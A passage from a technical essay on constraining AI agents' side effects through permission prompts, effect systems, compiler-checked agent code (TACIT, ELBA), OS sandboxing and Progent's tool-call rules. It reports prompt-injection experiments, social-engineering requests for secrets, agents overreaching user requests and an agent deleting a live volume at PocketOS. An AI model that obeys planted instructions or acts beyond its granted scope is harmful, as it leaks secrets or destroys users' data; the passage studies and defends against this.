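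Many people eventually turn permission prompts off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had bypassed permissions altogether or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and 80 involved automatic approval. Another 31 involved prompts that gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

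*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns against reading repeated approvals as a preference, since they may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to finish. For example, a host might stop asking about `archive_project` after 20 approvals, even though the user may have approved it only because they were busy.

### Asking less often and asking better questions

Letting software make more of the decisions can reduce the number of prompts. In Anthropic's experiment, an automated classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw, and its accuracy did not decline during a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Running commands in a sandbox can also make many prompts unnecessary. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that sandboxing reduced Claude Code's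 prompts by 84%.

Accurate declarations could also help by identifying the calls that need no prompt. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied a version in which the host labels the tools. A language model reads each tool's name, description and input schema and classifies it by its consequences. Users then choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for consequences such as spending money or deleting something.

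The labels were too unreliable to serve as a security boundary. In a simulation where users had chosen "never", the system failed to stop 14% of the tools in the forbidden category. Yan's model used only the published interface, so it would also miss any side effect the interface omitted.

The rules also worked poorly when the labels were correct. In a separate experiment with labels fixed in advance, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who had to approve every action allowed 40% of these overreaching actions. Participants with standing rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves.

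Fewer prompts did not lead to more careful answers, which suggests that fatigue was not the whole problem. People who had set rules may have felt that the system was already protecting them, but the study doesn't show whether they did. The two groups also faced different prompts, because "allow" and "never" rules removed some of them. Fewer prompts may save people effort without improving their decisions.

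Better information in the prompt does seem to help. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject an agent's proposed actions, using one of four types of prompt:

| What the prompt shows | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
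| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated in a sentence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more facts. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but with 20 volunteers per version, the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. The better prompts also took about twice as long to answer as the short description. Answering 50 of them in a session would take nearly half an hour, so a host would have to reserve them for a few important calls.

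For `archive_project`, if the five people on the team are among the 200 who can open the archive, a host could replace the bare name and identifier with "195 more people will be able to read these files". A user can judge that sentence without knowing anything about the tool. The host would have to compare the two access lists to write it.

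## Ruling out effects before the code runs

A compiler can enforce a declared ban on a side effect without relying on a model's judgment or a person's attention. Before the program runs, the compiler works out which side effects it might have and rejects it if any of them is forbidden. Most compilers for typed languages already reject code that adds a number to a date. An effect system extends this kind of check from values to side effects.

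### How an effect system works

Effect systems date back to work by John Lucassen and David Gifford at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the standard reference is their *Polymorphic Effect Systems* (1988). A year earlier, Lucassen's *Types and Effects* (1987) proposed languages in which every expression has both a type and an effect. The type describes the value an expression produces, and the effect describes what else happens when it runs. In the language Flix, for example, `1 + 2` has the type `Int32`, a whole number, and no effects. Printing a line has the type `Unit`, meaning that it returns nothing useful, and the effect `IO`, short for input and output (Flix, *Effect System*).

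Researchers write this as a judgment:

$$\Gamma \vdash e : \tau \;!\; \varepsilon$$

Here $\Gamma$ lists the types of the names that the code can use. The judgment means that the expression $e$ produces a value of type $\tau$ and has no effects outside the set $\varepsilon$. So $\varepsilon$ is a permitted list that the compiler calculates from the code, instead of one that the developer declares.

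Defining a function that sends email sends nothing. The email goes out only when something calls the function, so the function's type has to store the effects of a future call. In the rule for calls, these stored effects are the $\varepsilon$ above the arrow:

$$\frac{\Gamma \vdash f : \tau_1 \xrightarrow{\;\varepsilon\;} \tau_2 \;!\; \varepsilon_1 \qquad \Gamma \vdash a : \tau_1 \;!\; \varepsilon_2}{\Gamma \vdash f(a) : \tau_2 \;!\; \varepsilon_1 \cup \varepsilon_2 \cup \varepsilon}$$

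The effects of a call are those of working out which function to call, computing its argument, and running the function. For a series of steps, the compiler takes the union of their effects.

### A hidden email in archive_project

Suppose the code of `archive_project` looks like this, with the courtesy notice in a helper function called `record`:

```text
archive_project(p) =
    files = list_files(p)
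    move_to_archive(files)
    record(p)

record(p) =
    add_to_index(p)
    send_notice(members(p))
```

The functions at the bottom of the program come from a library, whose types give their effects. Listing files and looking up a project's members have the effect read. Moving files and adding to the archive's index have the effect write. `send_notice` takes a list of addresses and has the effect email. The compiler applies the call rule to the last line:

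$$\frac{\mathit{send\_notice} : \mathit{Addresses} \xrightarrow{\{\mathrm{email}\}} \mathit{Unit} \;!\; \emptyset \qquad \mathit{members}(p) : \mathit{Addresses} \;!\; \{\mathrm{read}\}}{\mathit{send\_notice}(\mathit{members}(p)) : \mathit{Unit} \;!\; \{\mathrm{read}, \mathrm{email}\}}$$

It then works outwards:

| Code | Computed effects |
|---|---|
| `send_notice(members(p))` | read, email |
| `record(p)` | read, write, email |
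| `list_files(p)` | read |
| `move_to_archive(files)` | write |
| `archive_project(p)` | read, write, email |

N2, the declaration that the tool contacts nobody, requires that the computed set contain no form of contact. But

$$\{\mathrm{read}, \mathrm{write}, \mathrm{email}\} \cap \mathit{Contact} = \{\mathrm{email}\} \neq \emptyset$$

so the compiler rejects the tool. The harmless name `record` makes no difference, because the email effect is part of the helper's type. If the developer declares that `record` only reads and writes, the compiler reports the error there instead. Nobody has to archive a project with an outside client on the member list to find the problem.

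Like the synopsis that Adam and colleagues' prototype writes, the computed set shows when N2 is false but can't settle N1. It can't settle N3 either.

An effect can be missing from a program's type because the program handled it internally. *Koka* (2014), which describes another language with an effect system, proves that a program without the exception effect in its type either runs forever or ends with an ordinary result, though it may raise and catch exceptions along the way. This is acceptable for exceptions, but a program can't undo an email it has already sent. The language for agent systems described in *ETAS* (2026) therefore keeps two records, so that a request remains in the program's summary even if a handler changes what the requested operation does.

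A set of effects also doesn't record their order, which matters for a rule such as "confirm before deleting". Some effect systems do track order. *Effect Systems as Abstract Interpretations* (2026) describes an existing one for locks, in which acquiring the same lock twice in a row has no valid effect, so the compiler rejects any program that does it. ETAS also lets developers restrict the order of an agent's requests. Its compiler checks what it can before the code runs, and a monitor checks the remaining paths at run time.

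### Why the computed set is too large

An effect system can't be exact because, by Rice's theorem (1953), no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behavior has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

No algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will send an email. If a program sends no email and you add a final line that sends one, the new program sends an email exactly when the original finishes. A perfect email checker could therefore determine whether any such program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs.

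A checker that always gives an answer must therefore sometimes be wrong, and its designers can only choose the direction. If it sometimes misses an effect, its approval guarantees nothing. Effect systems are designed to err the other way, so the computed set may contain effects that never happen but omits none that do. Testing has the opposite bias, since it finds only effects that occurred during the tests:

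$$\mathit{observed}(t) \subseteq \mathit{effects}(t) \subseteq \mathit{computed}(t)$$

If email is missing from the computed set, N2 holds for email on every call. If email is in the observed set, N2 is false. If email is in the computed set but no test has triggered it, we don't know whether N2 holds.

The compiler also rejects some safe programs. Suppose `archive_project` sends the notice only if a setting called `notify` is on, and the company never turns it on. The compiler can't determine the setting, so it includes the effects of both branches of the condition and rejects a tool that would never have sent the notice. The developer can fix this by building a version without the notice, which is also safer, since somebody might change the setting later.

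Other rejections are harder to justify. *Qualified Types with Boolean Algebras* (Lee, Starup and colleagues, 2025) describes a task queue in Flix. A programmer adds one task that prints the current user's name and another that prints the current hour. Both are harmless, but the compiler gives the queue the effects of the first task and then rejects the second because its effects differ. This error arises because the compiler requires equal sets of effects where a larger set covering both tasks would be enough, not because of any limit imposed by Rice's theorem.

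### Excluding an effect from an argument

Some functions run code that a caller supplies. For example, `archive_project` might accept a function for renaming each file. The developer of `archive_project` can't list that function's effects, because someone else will write it later. Effect systems handle this with a variable, often written `ef`, which stands for whatever effects the supplied function has. Unless the variable is restricted, those effects could include sending email.

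Lutze, Madsen and colleagues (2023), in *With or Without You*, added effect exclusion to Flix, which lets a function accept code with any effects except those in a given set. Lee and colleagues use it in their task queue. A task that waits for something, such as keyboard input, would hold up all the others, so the queue accepts only tasks of this type:

```text
f: Unit -> Unit \ ef - Block
```

The effect, written after the backslash, permits everything in `ef` except `Block`, the effect of waiting. The compiler accepts a task that prints "Hello" and rejects one that reads a line from the keyboard. With `ef - Email` instead, the renaming function could read files or write to a log but couldn't send a message.

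Programmers don't have to work out `ef` themselves. Flix uses Algorithm W, a standard method that gives each unknown type a variable, collects equations from the way the code uses it, and solves them. Lutze and colleagues extended it to equations between sets, which they solve by Boolean unification. Subtracting an effect is the same as intersecting with its complement, so for the printing task the equation is

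$$\mathit{ef} \cap \overline{\{\mathrm{Block}\}} = \{\mathrm{IO}\}$$

and $\mathit{ef} = \{\mathrm{IO}\}$ solves it. For the keyboard task the right side is $\{\mathrm{Block}, \mathrm{IO}\}$. The left side can never contain Block, whatever $\mathit{ef}$ is, so the equation has no solution and the compiler reports an error.

Automatic inference matters for adoption. In *Lightweight Polymorphic Effects*, Rytz, Odersky and Haller count only one effect system in a widely used industrial language, Java's checked exceptions. These require a method to list certain exceptions it may throw. They attribute the scarcity of such systems to the extra text that effect systems require, especially for functions that accept other functions.

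Lutze and colleagues proved that a program accepted by their system never performs an excluded effect. They found 59 pieces of open-source code that needed exclusion to be correct, and rewrote them in Flix. According to the record of their code, ICFP's *With or Without You Programming with Effect Exclusion* (2023), comments in the original projects pointed to the need. The projects' developers had thus declared non-effects, but in comments, which compilers ignore. Lee and colleagues later supplied a machine-checked proof for an improved version of the system. The improved version accepts a larger set of effects where a smaller one would do, which removed all 47 workarounds for the old rule from Flix's standard library.

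Pham, Bračevac and colleagues (2026), in *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)*, brought exclusion to the programming language Scala and reproduced all 59 cases. They arrange kinds of effect in a tree that anyone can extend. Excluding one kind also excludes every kind below it, including those that other developers add later. For example, if the developer of a new chat library classifies it under contact, every existing exclusion of contact covers it.

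The Scala system can also restrict one particular object. In an example from Google's cloud library, a function may use a database transaction but must not commit it or roll it back, because the surrounding code does that. The Scala version forbids committing that specific transaction, rather than all transactions as the Flix version does. The tradeoff is that Scala developers must write exclusions by hand in a library's public interface, though Scala's whole standard library needed only 151. Flix can also require that two unknown functions have no effects in common, which these Scala types can't express.

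### Checking programs that an agent writes

A compiler can also check what an agent does with its tools if the agent writes a program instead of calling them one at a time. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) gives an example using ELBA, its system for Haskell. A public calculator uses a model to write code whose result must have the type `Int`. If a user asks it to delete the server's files and then compute a factorial, the model may write a program that does both. But in Haskell, code that interacts with the outside world has `IO` in its type, and so does any code that contains it. The program therefore doesn't match the type `Int`, and the compiler rejects it before any of it runs.

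Unlike a calculator, most agents need some effects. TACIT, a system by Odersky and colleagues, is designed for agents that have to work with secrets without leaking them. It runs as an MCP server, so users can keep their existing agent. The agent sends Scala code as the argument of a tool call, and the server runs the code only if it passes the compiler's checks.

TACIT tracks capabilities, which are values that give a program access to a resource such as a file or a network connection. A program can affect the world only through the capabilities it holds, and Scala's types record them. A function that takes text and writes it to the file `f` has the type `String ->{f} Unit`. The braces list its capture set, the capabilities it might use. A function of type `String -> Unit`, with no braces, holds no capabilities, so it cannot write a file, contact a server or print to the screen. A capture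 set plays the same role as an effect set, but it names a particular file rather than writing to files in general.

Secret data arrives in a wrapper called `Classified`, which the agent's code can't open. The code can use the wrapper's `map` method to apply a function to the contents, but `map` accepts only functions that hold no capabilities, and it puts the result in a new wrapper. The agent can therefore count the words in a secret contract, but it can't read the count.

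Here is a program that TACIT accepts, adapted from the paper:

```scala
val notes = requestFileSystem("/data") {
  val contract = readClassified("secret/contract.txt")
  chat("Summarize:", contract)
}
println(notes)
```

1. `requestFileSystem` creates a capability for the folder `/data` that is valid only inside the braces.
2. `readClassified` uses it to read the contract and returns a `Classified[String]`, which is wrapped text.
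3. `chat` sends the text to a second language model that the user trusts with secrets, such as one on the user's own machine. Given wrapped text, it returns wrapped text.
4. The summary leaves the braces. The compiler allows this because wrapped text holds no capability. If the agent tried to return a function that could still read files in `/data`, that function's type would mention the expired capability, and the compiler would reject it.
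5. `println` prints to two places. The user's terminal shows the summary, while the agent receives only `Classified(****)`.

The agent has summarized a document that it never saw. In the paper's experiments, a program much like the following one failed to compile:

```scala
requestFileSystem("secrets") {
  val key = readClassified("/secrets/github.txt")
  key.map { k => println(k) }
}
```

Printing needs an output capability. The function passed to `map` therefore has type `String ->{out} Unit`, where `out` stands for that capability, but `map` requires `String -> Unit`. The compiler reports that the capability "cannot flow into capture set {}". It checks the whole program before running any of it, so the agent's code never reads the key.

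The compiler also rejected a program that may have been harmless. An agent tried to write secret recommendations to a file from inside `map`, and the path suggests that the file was in the secrets folder too. The compiler doesn't consider the path, and it rejected the function for holding a file capability. The agent could have used `writeClassified`, which accepts wrapped text and checks at run time that the destination is protected.

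These types come closer to N3 than any declaration in MCP, but they track whether text stays in its wrapper and don't check who can read a folder. If the company marked the archive as a protected location even though all 200 employees could open it, a program could move a confidential contract there and still compile.

### How well TACIT worked

Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT on a sample software project with a folder of secrets, including API keys and classified documents. They paired 12 ordinary tasks with 10 prompt injections each, which made 120 trials. In 11 more, the user asked for secrets, either openly or while posing as someone with authority, such as a system administrator. Each of two models went through all 131 trials twice, once with the secrets wrapped and once with them as plain text. A trial counted as safe if no secret appeared in the agent's output:

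| Model | Safe trials, wrapped secrets | Safe trials, plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 131 of 131 | 129 of 131 (98.5%) |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 131 of 131 | 120 of 131 (91.6%) |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every injection even without wrapping, so wrapping changed the outcome in only two of its trials, both of which used social engineering. MiniMax M2.5 leaked secrets in three of the injection trials and in eight of the 11 where the user asked for them. Wrapping the secrets didn't make the models less useful. In the 120 trials that paired an ordinary task with an injection, Claude completed the task 99.2% of the time with wrapped secrets and 83.3% without. The rate was lower without wrapping partly because Claude sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection.

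By themselves, 131 safe trials are modest evidence. Even if they were a random sample of real use, the leak rate could be as high as 2.3% by the rule of three. The compiler gives a better reason to expect no leaks, because it applies the same rules to every program, including untested ones.

TACIT also did well on AgentDojo, a common test of prompt injection in simulated banking, office, chat and travel tasks. In 1,926 trials with two other models, only one attack was scored as successful. The attacker had planted praise for a rival hotel in another hotel's reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews, which counted as a successful attack because AgentDojo's scoring checked only for the rival hotel's name. TACIT's success on the users' own tasks varied more. With the model o4-mini-high, it completed 53% of the office tasks, compared with a published 81% for CaMeL, an earlier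 system that tracks untrusted data while a program runs.

Writing Scala did not make agents worse at ordinary work. τ²-bench simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, and each figure below averages ten runs of every task:

| Model | Airline, tool calls | Airline, TACIT | Retail, tool calls | Retail, TACIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 43.8% | 45.2% | 53.3% | 57.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 58.4% | 61.0% | 75.1% | 77.5% |
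| DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.8% | 58.6% | 74.6% | 75.5% |

The gains range from 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points. Odersky and colleagues attribute them to structured results and to the compiler's error messages, which help a model correct itself. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software bugs, MiniMax M2.5 fixed 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% without it, a difference of five bugs.

Between 0.32% and 7.93% of the programs in τ²-bench needed at least one retry, depending on the model and domain. These programs needed between 1.06 and 1.39 retries on average. Compiling a program usually took less than a second, much less than the model took to write it. Many of the recurring errors were unrelated to safety. For example, models often treated the dollar sign as an ordinary character in Scala text, where it has a special meaning.

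But the airline and shop tools return ordinary data, not wrapped data, so these results measure how writing typed Scala affects performance and give little evidence about the effect of a strict policy. Zhou and colleagues measured the policy's effect with ELBA. Four recent models resisted all of AgentDojo's chat attacks unaided, so the researchers simulated a worse case in which a compromised agent always obeys the attacker. Without a policy, the models resisted 58% to 84% of the injections and completed 67% to 76% of the users' tasks. With a policy, they resisted every injection but completed only 40% to 48% of the tasks.

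This policy lowers an agent's privileges to those of the least trusted source it has read, and ELBA enforces it partly with run-time checks, so the loss isn't due to types alone. The loss does show that a strict rule can block much legitimate work even when enforcement is perfect. Zhou and colleagues suggest using such a system as a filter, so that people need to approve only the actions it can't show to be safe.

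### What TACIT trusts and what escapes it

TACIT's guarantee depends on the Scala compiler, the system that runs the compiled code, TACIT's own library and the model that processes secrets. The library's reusable part is about 1,000 lines, short enough to review carefully. Each new domain also needs typed functions for its tools, which take a few hundred lines for the airline or the shop.

The compiler has to prevent an agent from hiding a capability. Scala normally has features that would allow this, such as unchecked type conversions, so TACIT compiles agents' code in a safe mode that forbids them. Researchers have machine-checked proofs for the underlying type system, but nobody has yet proved that safe mode provides all its intended guarantees.

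Library code sometimes needs the forbidden features. For example, a function may store earlier results in a table in memory to avoid computing them again, a change that no caller can detect. Its developer can mark it `@assumeSafe`, and the compiler then accepts it without applying safe mode's restrictions. The developer is responsible for confirming, by hand or by proof, that the code is safe. Until someone does, its status is "assumed", in the terms of the repaired `archive_project` declaration.

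Even careful library authors make mistakes about effects. Pham and colleagues, whose group also built TACIT, describe one in Scala's standard library. `Try` runs a piece of code and stores any exception it raises. It was typed as if the stored result held no capabilities, but retrieving the result can raise the exception again. The researchers corrected the type, which required their new way of classifying capabilities.

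Several kinds of harm are outside the guarantee altogether:

- **External programs.** An agent may be allowed to run commands from a fixed list, but the compiler can't see what they do. Odersky and colleagues recommend listing only specific safe commands and adding a sandbox where security is critical. One of their examples, the build tool sbt, runs code from the project's own build files, which an agent with write access could change.
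- **Timing.** A function that holds no capabilities can still take longer when a secret begins with a certain letter. An agent that measures the delay learns something about the secret, and it can repeat the trick.
- **Permitted mistakes.** The file capability includes deletion. An agent that may work in a folder can delete the wrong file there, and its program will compile.

The last of these is closest to what happened at PocketOS. Types could have kept the agent from using a token it had not received as a capability, but they could not have indicated which volume served live customers.

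TACIT and ELBA both combine types with run-time checks for N1, because it depends on paths that a program may compute while it runs. In ELBA, a program has to open a file starting from a folder it already has permission to use, and can't just write out the file's path as text. The library follows any shortcut to its real destination before allowing access. That check would have stopped `archive_project` from moving the other projects' templates.

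### Servers whose code nobody can see

An effect system needs the code of every function a program calls, or at least a type that someone has checked against that code. A remote server provides neither. If `archive_project` runs on its developer's machine, the only effect a compiler on the user's side can establish is that the program sends a request to that server:

$$\mathit{archive\_project}(p) : \mathit{Text} \;!\; \{\mathrm{network}\}$$

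The compiler cannot check anything that happens outside the code it reads. *$\lambda_A$* (2026), which proposes a small typed language for combining agents, suggests an effect system as future work, in which every tool call would have the same effect, `io`. This is safe, but it does not distinguish a tool that emails the client from one that does not.

A developer could instead write a more specific type for the remote tool, one that includes no form of contact. The compiler would accept this type and check the agent's programs against it, but the type would be an unverified claim, so N2 would be no more reliable than an MCP annotation. TACIT itself depends on one such claim. The type of `chat` holds no capabilities, and the compiler ensures that the agent passes it none, but whoever runs the model behind `chat` controls whether it retains each secret after answering.

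Types can still control what the agent sends. If a remote tool accepts only ordinary text, the agent can't send it a wrapped contract. This protects secrets that would have to pass through the agent's program. It doesn't help with `archive_project`, which receives only a project identifier and reads the files using its own access to the drive.

If the company can get the source code, it can compile the tool with N2 as part of its type and run the result on its own machines. If the developer keeps the code private, the company can still decide which credentials and network connections the server gets.

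## Withholding the power to cause an effect

A company that can't read a server's code can still limit what the code is able to do, for example by running `archive_project` on a machine with no route to a mail server. The company doesn't have to judge the code, but somebody has to work out which powers the tool needs.

### Least privilege and fail-safe defaults

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. One of them, least privilege, is mainly meant to limit the damage from an accident or error. It also makes accidents easier to investigate. If only two programs can delete templates, an auditor has only two to check when templates disappear.

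Another principle, fail-safe defaults, is to refuse access unless a rule permits it. Saltzer and Schroeder prefer it for the same reason that favors listing what is permitted: people notice a missing permission because the tool stops working and somebody complains.

They also explain that non-effects are hard to establish because preventing all unauthorized use is a negative requirement. A proof has to show that the designers anticipated every possible threat. Withholding a power shortens the proof, because if a tool can't send email, nobody has to consider every reason it might.

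### Object capabilities

Most programs run with all the powers of the user who started them. When a program tries to open a template, the operating system allows it if the user may open that file, whether or not the program needs it. Security researchers call this ambient authority.

An object capability is an unforgeable reference that identifies a resource and grants the power to use it. Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn described capabilities in 1966, and Mark Miller's 2006 dissertation, *Robust Composition*, developed the version for programs built from objects. Code can use a resource only if it started with a reference to it, created the resource, or received the reference from other code that had it, so knowing a file's name isn't enough to use the file.

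A non-effect therefore follows from a missing reference. If $R$ is the set of references that tool $t$ has, and $\mathit{reach}(R)$ is everything it can affect through them, then

$$\mathit{effects}(t) \subseteq \mathit{reach}(R)$$

This is a permitted list that nobody has to check against the code, because the code cannot exceed it. Working out $\mathit{reach}(R)$ is difficult because it includes indirect effects. Suppose a tool can only add files to a folder, but another program watches that folder and emails the staff whenever a file appears. The tool has no network access, yet it can cause an email. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a similar difficulty with access lists. Checking a file's list for O'Hara's name doesn't show whether O'Hara could read the file, because O'Hara may be able to change the list.

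### Giving archive_project one handle and no network

In an invented notation, a host could run the tool on a project named Harbour like this:

```text
workspace    = drive.restrict_to("projects/harbour", "archive/harbour")
handle, stop = make_revocable(workspace)
archive_project(handle)
stop()
```

1. The host has a reference to the whole drive. From it, the host makes a weaker reference, a directory handle that covers only the project's folder and its place in the archive. Making a weaker capability from a stronger one is called attenuation. The handle could also omit some operations, for example by letting the tool add files to the archive but not delete any.
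2. The host wraps the handle in a small intermediary, which forwards the tool's requests to the drive until someone calls `stop`.
3. The tool receives the handle instead of a project identifier, and it receives no reference to a network connection or a mail program.
4. After the call, the host turns the intermediary off. This is revocation. If the tool's code had scheduled more work for midnight, that work would fail.

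N1, which rules out changes outside the project and the archive, holds because the tool can't write anywhere else. The shortcut to the shared templates is only the text of a path. As long as the drive checks where a shortcut leads, the tool can't use it to reach anything outside the two folders.

N2 holds for the tool's own code, because the line that would send the courtesy notice has no means of sending it. The company still has to check that no other program sends messages when files arrive in the archive.

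The handle can guarantee N3, the ban on new readers, only if the company chooses the archive folder well. If only the project's team can open `archive/harbour`, and the handle doesn't let the tool change access rights, the tool can't put the files anywhere other people could read them. Saltzer and Schroeder call this confinement, which means letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring it can't release it.

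Saltzer and Schroeder note that revoking access while a program is using it can cause severe disruption, but waiting until the program finishes may be unacceptable. If the host calls `stop` after the tool has moved 100 of the 214 files, the project is split between two folders.

### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy named this problem in 1988, after an incident with a compiler at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The compiler could write to a system folder because it recorded usage statistics there. It also let users name a file for debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same system folder. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

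The compiler was a confused deputy, a program whose caller leads it to use its broad powers for something the caller isn't allowed to do. The operating system checked whether the compiler was allowed to write to the file, but not whose request the compiler was carrying out.

A shared access token can let an agent do things its user isn't permitted to do. Suppose the archive server uses one token for the whole drive, and an intern's agent calls `archive_project` with the identifier of a board project that the intern can't open. The drive allows the move because the token is valid. The server could check the intern's permissions, but then every tool's developer would have to remember to write that check. With capabilities, the caller passes a handle with the request, and the intern has no handle for the board's project.

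An agent can also be a confused deputy. An outsider can't send email from a user's account, but the user's agent can, and a planted instruction may lead it to do so. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats prompt injection in agents as a problem of authorization rather than of harmful text. Giving the agent only the handles it needs for its current task doesn't stop planted instructions from misleading it, but it limits what an outsider can gain.

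### OpenBSD's pledge and unveil

The closest precedent for an enforced declaration of effects a program will not cause is the *pledge* system call in OpenBSD, a free operating system that emphasizes security. A program uses it to list the kinds of operation it will still need, out of about three dozen. All the others become unavailable, and in most cases the kernel kills the program if it tries to use one. Later calls can shorten the list but never lengthen it.

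A companion call, documented in OpenBSD's *unveil*, does the same for files. It hides the file system from the program except for the paths the program names, each with its own permissions.

The developer of `archive_project` could put these lines near the start of the program:

```c
unveil("/projects/harbour", "rwc");
unveil("/archive/harbour", "rwc");
pledge("stdio rpath wpath cpath", NULL);
```

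The letters `rwc` allow the program to read, write, and create or remove files under each path. The `pledge` line permits basic operations on memory and open files (`stdio`), and reading, writing, creating and removing files. It leaves out `inet`, which internet connections require, and `exec`, which the program would need to start a separate mail program. It also leaves out `unveil`, so the program can't reveal more paths. The two `unveil` lines enforce N1, and the `pledge` line enforces N2.

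The order of the calls matters, because `stdio` also covers connections that are already open. If the program connected to a mail server before calling `pledge`, it could keep using that connection. A local MCP server doesn't need the network to receive its calls, because it can receive them through standard input.

Killing the program can also leave a task half done. In the code for `archive_project`, the notice comes after the move, so the kernel would kill the program when all the files were already in the archive. The agent would receive no reply and might conclude that nothing had happened and try again. A program can avoid this with another option, `error`, which makes a forbidden operation return an error instead.

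These calls mostly protect against bugs and against attackers who take over an honest developer's program, since a dishonest developer can leave them out. A host can impose a list of promises on a program it starts, even one it didn't write, which would enforce N2 from outside. It can't enforce N1 this way with `unveil`, because `unveil` restrictions lapse when a new program starts. The manual also warns against hiding files from arbitrary programs, which malfunction badly when their files disappear.

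Writing the list takes work because a developer has to study the interfaces that the program calls, as OpenBSD cautions. The categories are also broad. A program that promises `inet` so that it can reach one archive provider can connect to any other address on the internet.

### Restrictions in Linux, WebAssembly and the cloud

Linux's seccomp mechanism filters system calls, the requests a program makes to the kernel. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, a filter can examine the number that identifies a call and the call's direct arguments, but not data stored elsewhere in memory. A filter could therefore block every network connection, but it couldn't distinguish the project's folder from the templates, because file paths are stored elsewhere. This limitation is deliberate, because otherwise a program could change the path after the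 filter had checked it. The documentation describes seccomp as a component for building sandboxes, not a sandbox in itself.

Landlock, another Linux mechanism, can apply different rules to different folders. A program can use it to permanently restrict itself and every program it starts from then on (Salaün, 2026, *Landlock*). A small launcher could therefore enforce N1 without any help from the developer by restricting itself to the two folders and then starting `archive_project`.

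Landlock blocks any access that its rules don't allow, but only for the kinds of access those rules list as governed. Every unlisted kind remains unrestricted. The first two versions of the interface had no way to govern truncation, so a restricted program could still empty files. If the kernel lacks Landlock, the example code in the documentation prints a message and continues. That is reasonable when Landlock is an extra precaution, but a host that relies on it for N1 should refuse to start the tool.

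WebAssembly, a format for programs that run inside another program called a runtime, comes closer to object capabilities. The code inside can't make system calls and can only call functions that the runtime supplies. WASI is a standard set of these functions, which gives access to files through directory handles that the runtime opens in advance. A host could pass `archive_project` handles for just the two folders. But the developer has to build the tool for WebAssembly and replace any library that needs an ordinary operating system.

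Cloud providers restrict access at the resource instead of around the program. In Amazon Web Services, a request fails unless a rule allows it, and an explicit denial overrides every rule that allows it. A company could deny the power to change templates to everyone except the template team. This denial would apply wherever the tool's code runs, even if a colleague later gave the archive server far too much access. An enforced ban on deleting volumes would have stopped the request at PocketOS regardless of what the agent had guessed. But a denial only covers the operations it lists, so it may miss one that the provider adds later.

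| Mechanism | Can it limit file changes to one project and its archive? | Can it limit contact to one archive provider? |
|---|---|---|
| pledge and unveil | yes, if the program restricts itself | no |
| seccomp | no | no |
| Landlock | yes | no |
| WASI | yes | yes, if the runtime supplies only that connection |
| Explicit denial in the cloud | yes, for files stored there | no |

Landlock can't limit contact to one provider because its network rules specify ports, which identify the type of service but not who runs it. A rule that allows ordinary web traffic therefore allows it to every website. A company that rents its archive needs an additional control for N2, such as a proxy that forwards traffic to the provider and drops the rest.

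### Progent's rules for tool calls

These mechanisms restrict a tool's code, but an agent can also cause harm by choosing the wrong tool or arguments. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) describes a test in which four models each faced 500 prompt injections in each of two agent designs. On average, the attacks succeeded 90.6% of the time in one design and 79.1% in the other. More capable models tended to do worse because they were better at following complex instructions, including the attacker's. ELBA's developers found that newer models resisted standard attacks much better. A host can also check the agent's calls itself.

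Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, present a system that does this. (They are not the teams that studied MCP tool descriptions.) Progent sits between the agent and its tools and compares each call with a list of rules. A rule for the running example might be:

```text
allow archive_project when { project_id == "harbour" },
    fallback return "You may archive only Harbour."
```

A Progent rule names a tool, sets conditions on its arguments, and specifies what happens if the rule blocks a call. Progent can then return a message to the agent, ask the user, or stop the agent. It applies rules that forbid calls before rules that allow them, and blocks any call that matches no rule.

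A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request, before the agent has read anything that an outsider could have planted. As the agent works, the model may propose changes. For example, it might learn from an email that the task also requires posting a message. A solver, which is a program that decides whether logical formulas can be true, then compares the two sets of rules. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that the current rules $P$ allow, new rules $P'$ take effect automatically only if

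$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

Any other change needs approval. A planted instruction may fool the model that writes the rules, but it can't add to the agent's powers unless a person or an automatic setting approves the change.

A company can also set fixed rules that apply to every task. It has to explicitly forbid anything it wants to exclude, because a call that the fixed rules don't mention is then checked against the task's own rules, which may allow it. Shi and colleagues state that the combined rules never allow a call that the fixed rules don't allow, but their algorithm doesn't guarantee this.

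Progent limits what an agent can request by checking only the tool's name and arguments. It would stop an agent from archiving the wrong project, but once it allowed the call to archive Harbour, the original `archive_project` would still send its notice. Progent therefore can't enforce N1, N2 or N3 on the tool's own code.

### How well Progent works

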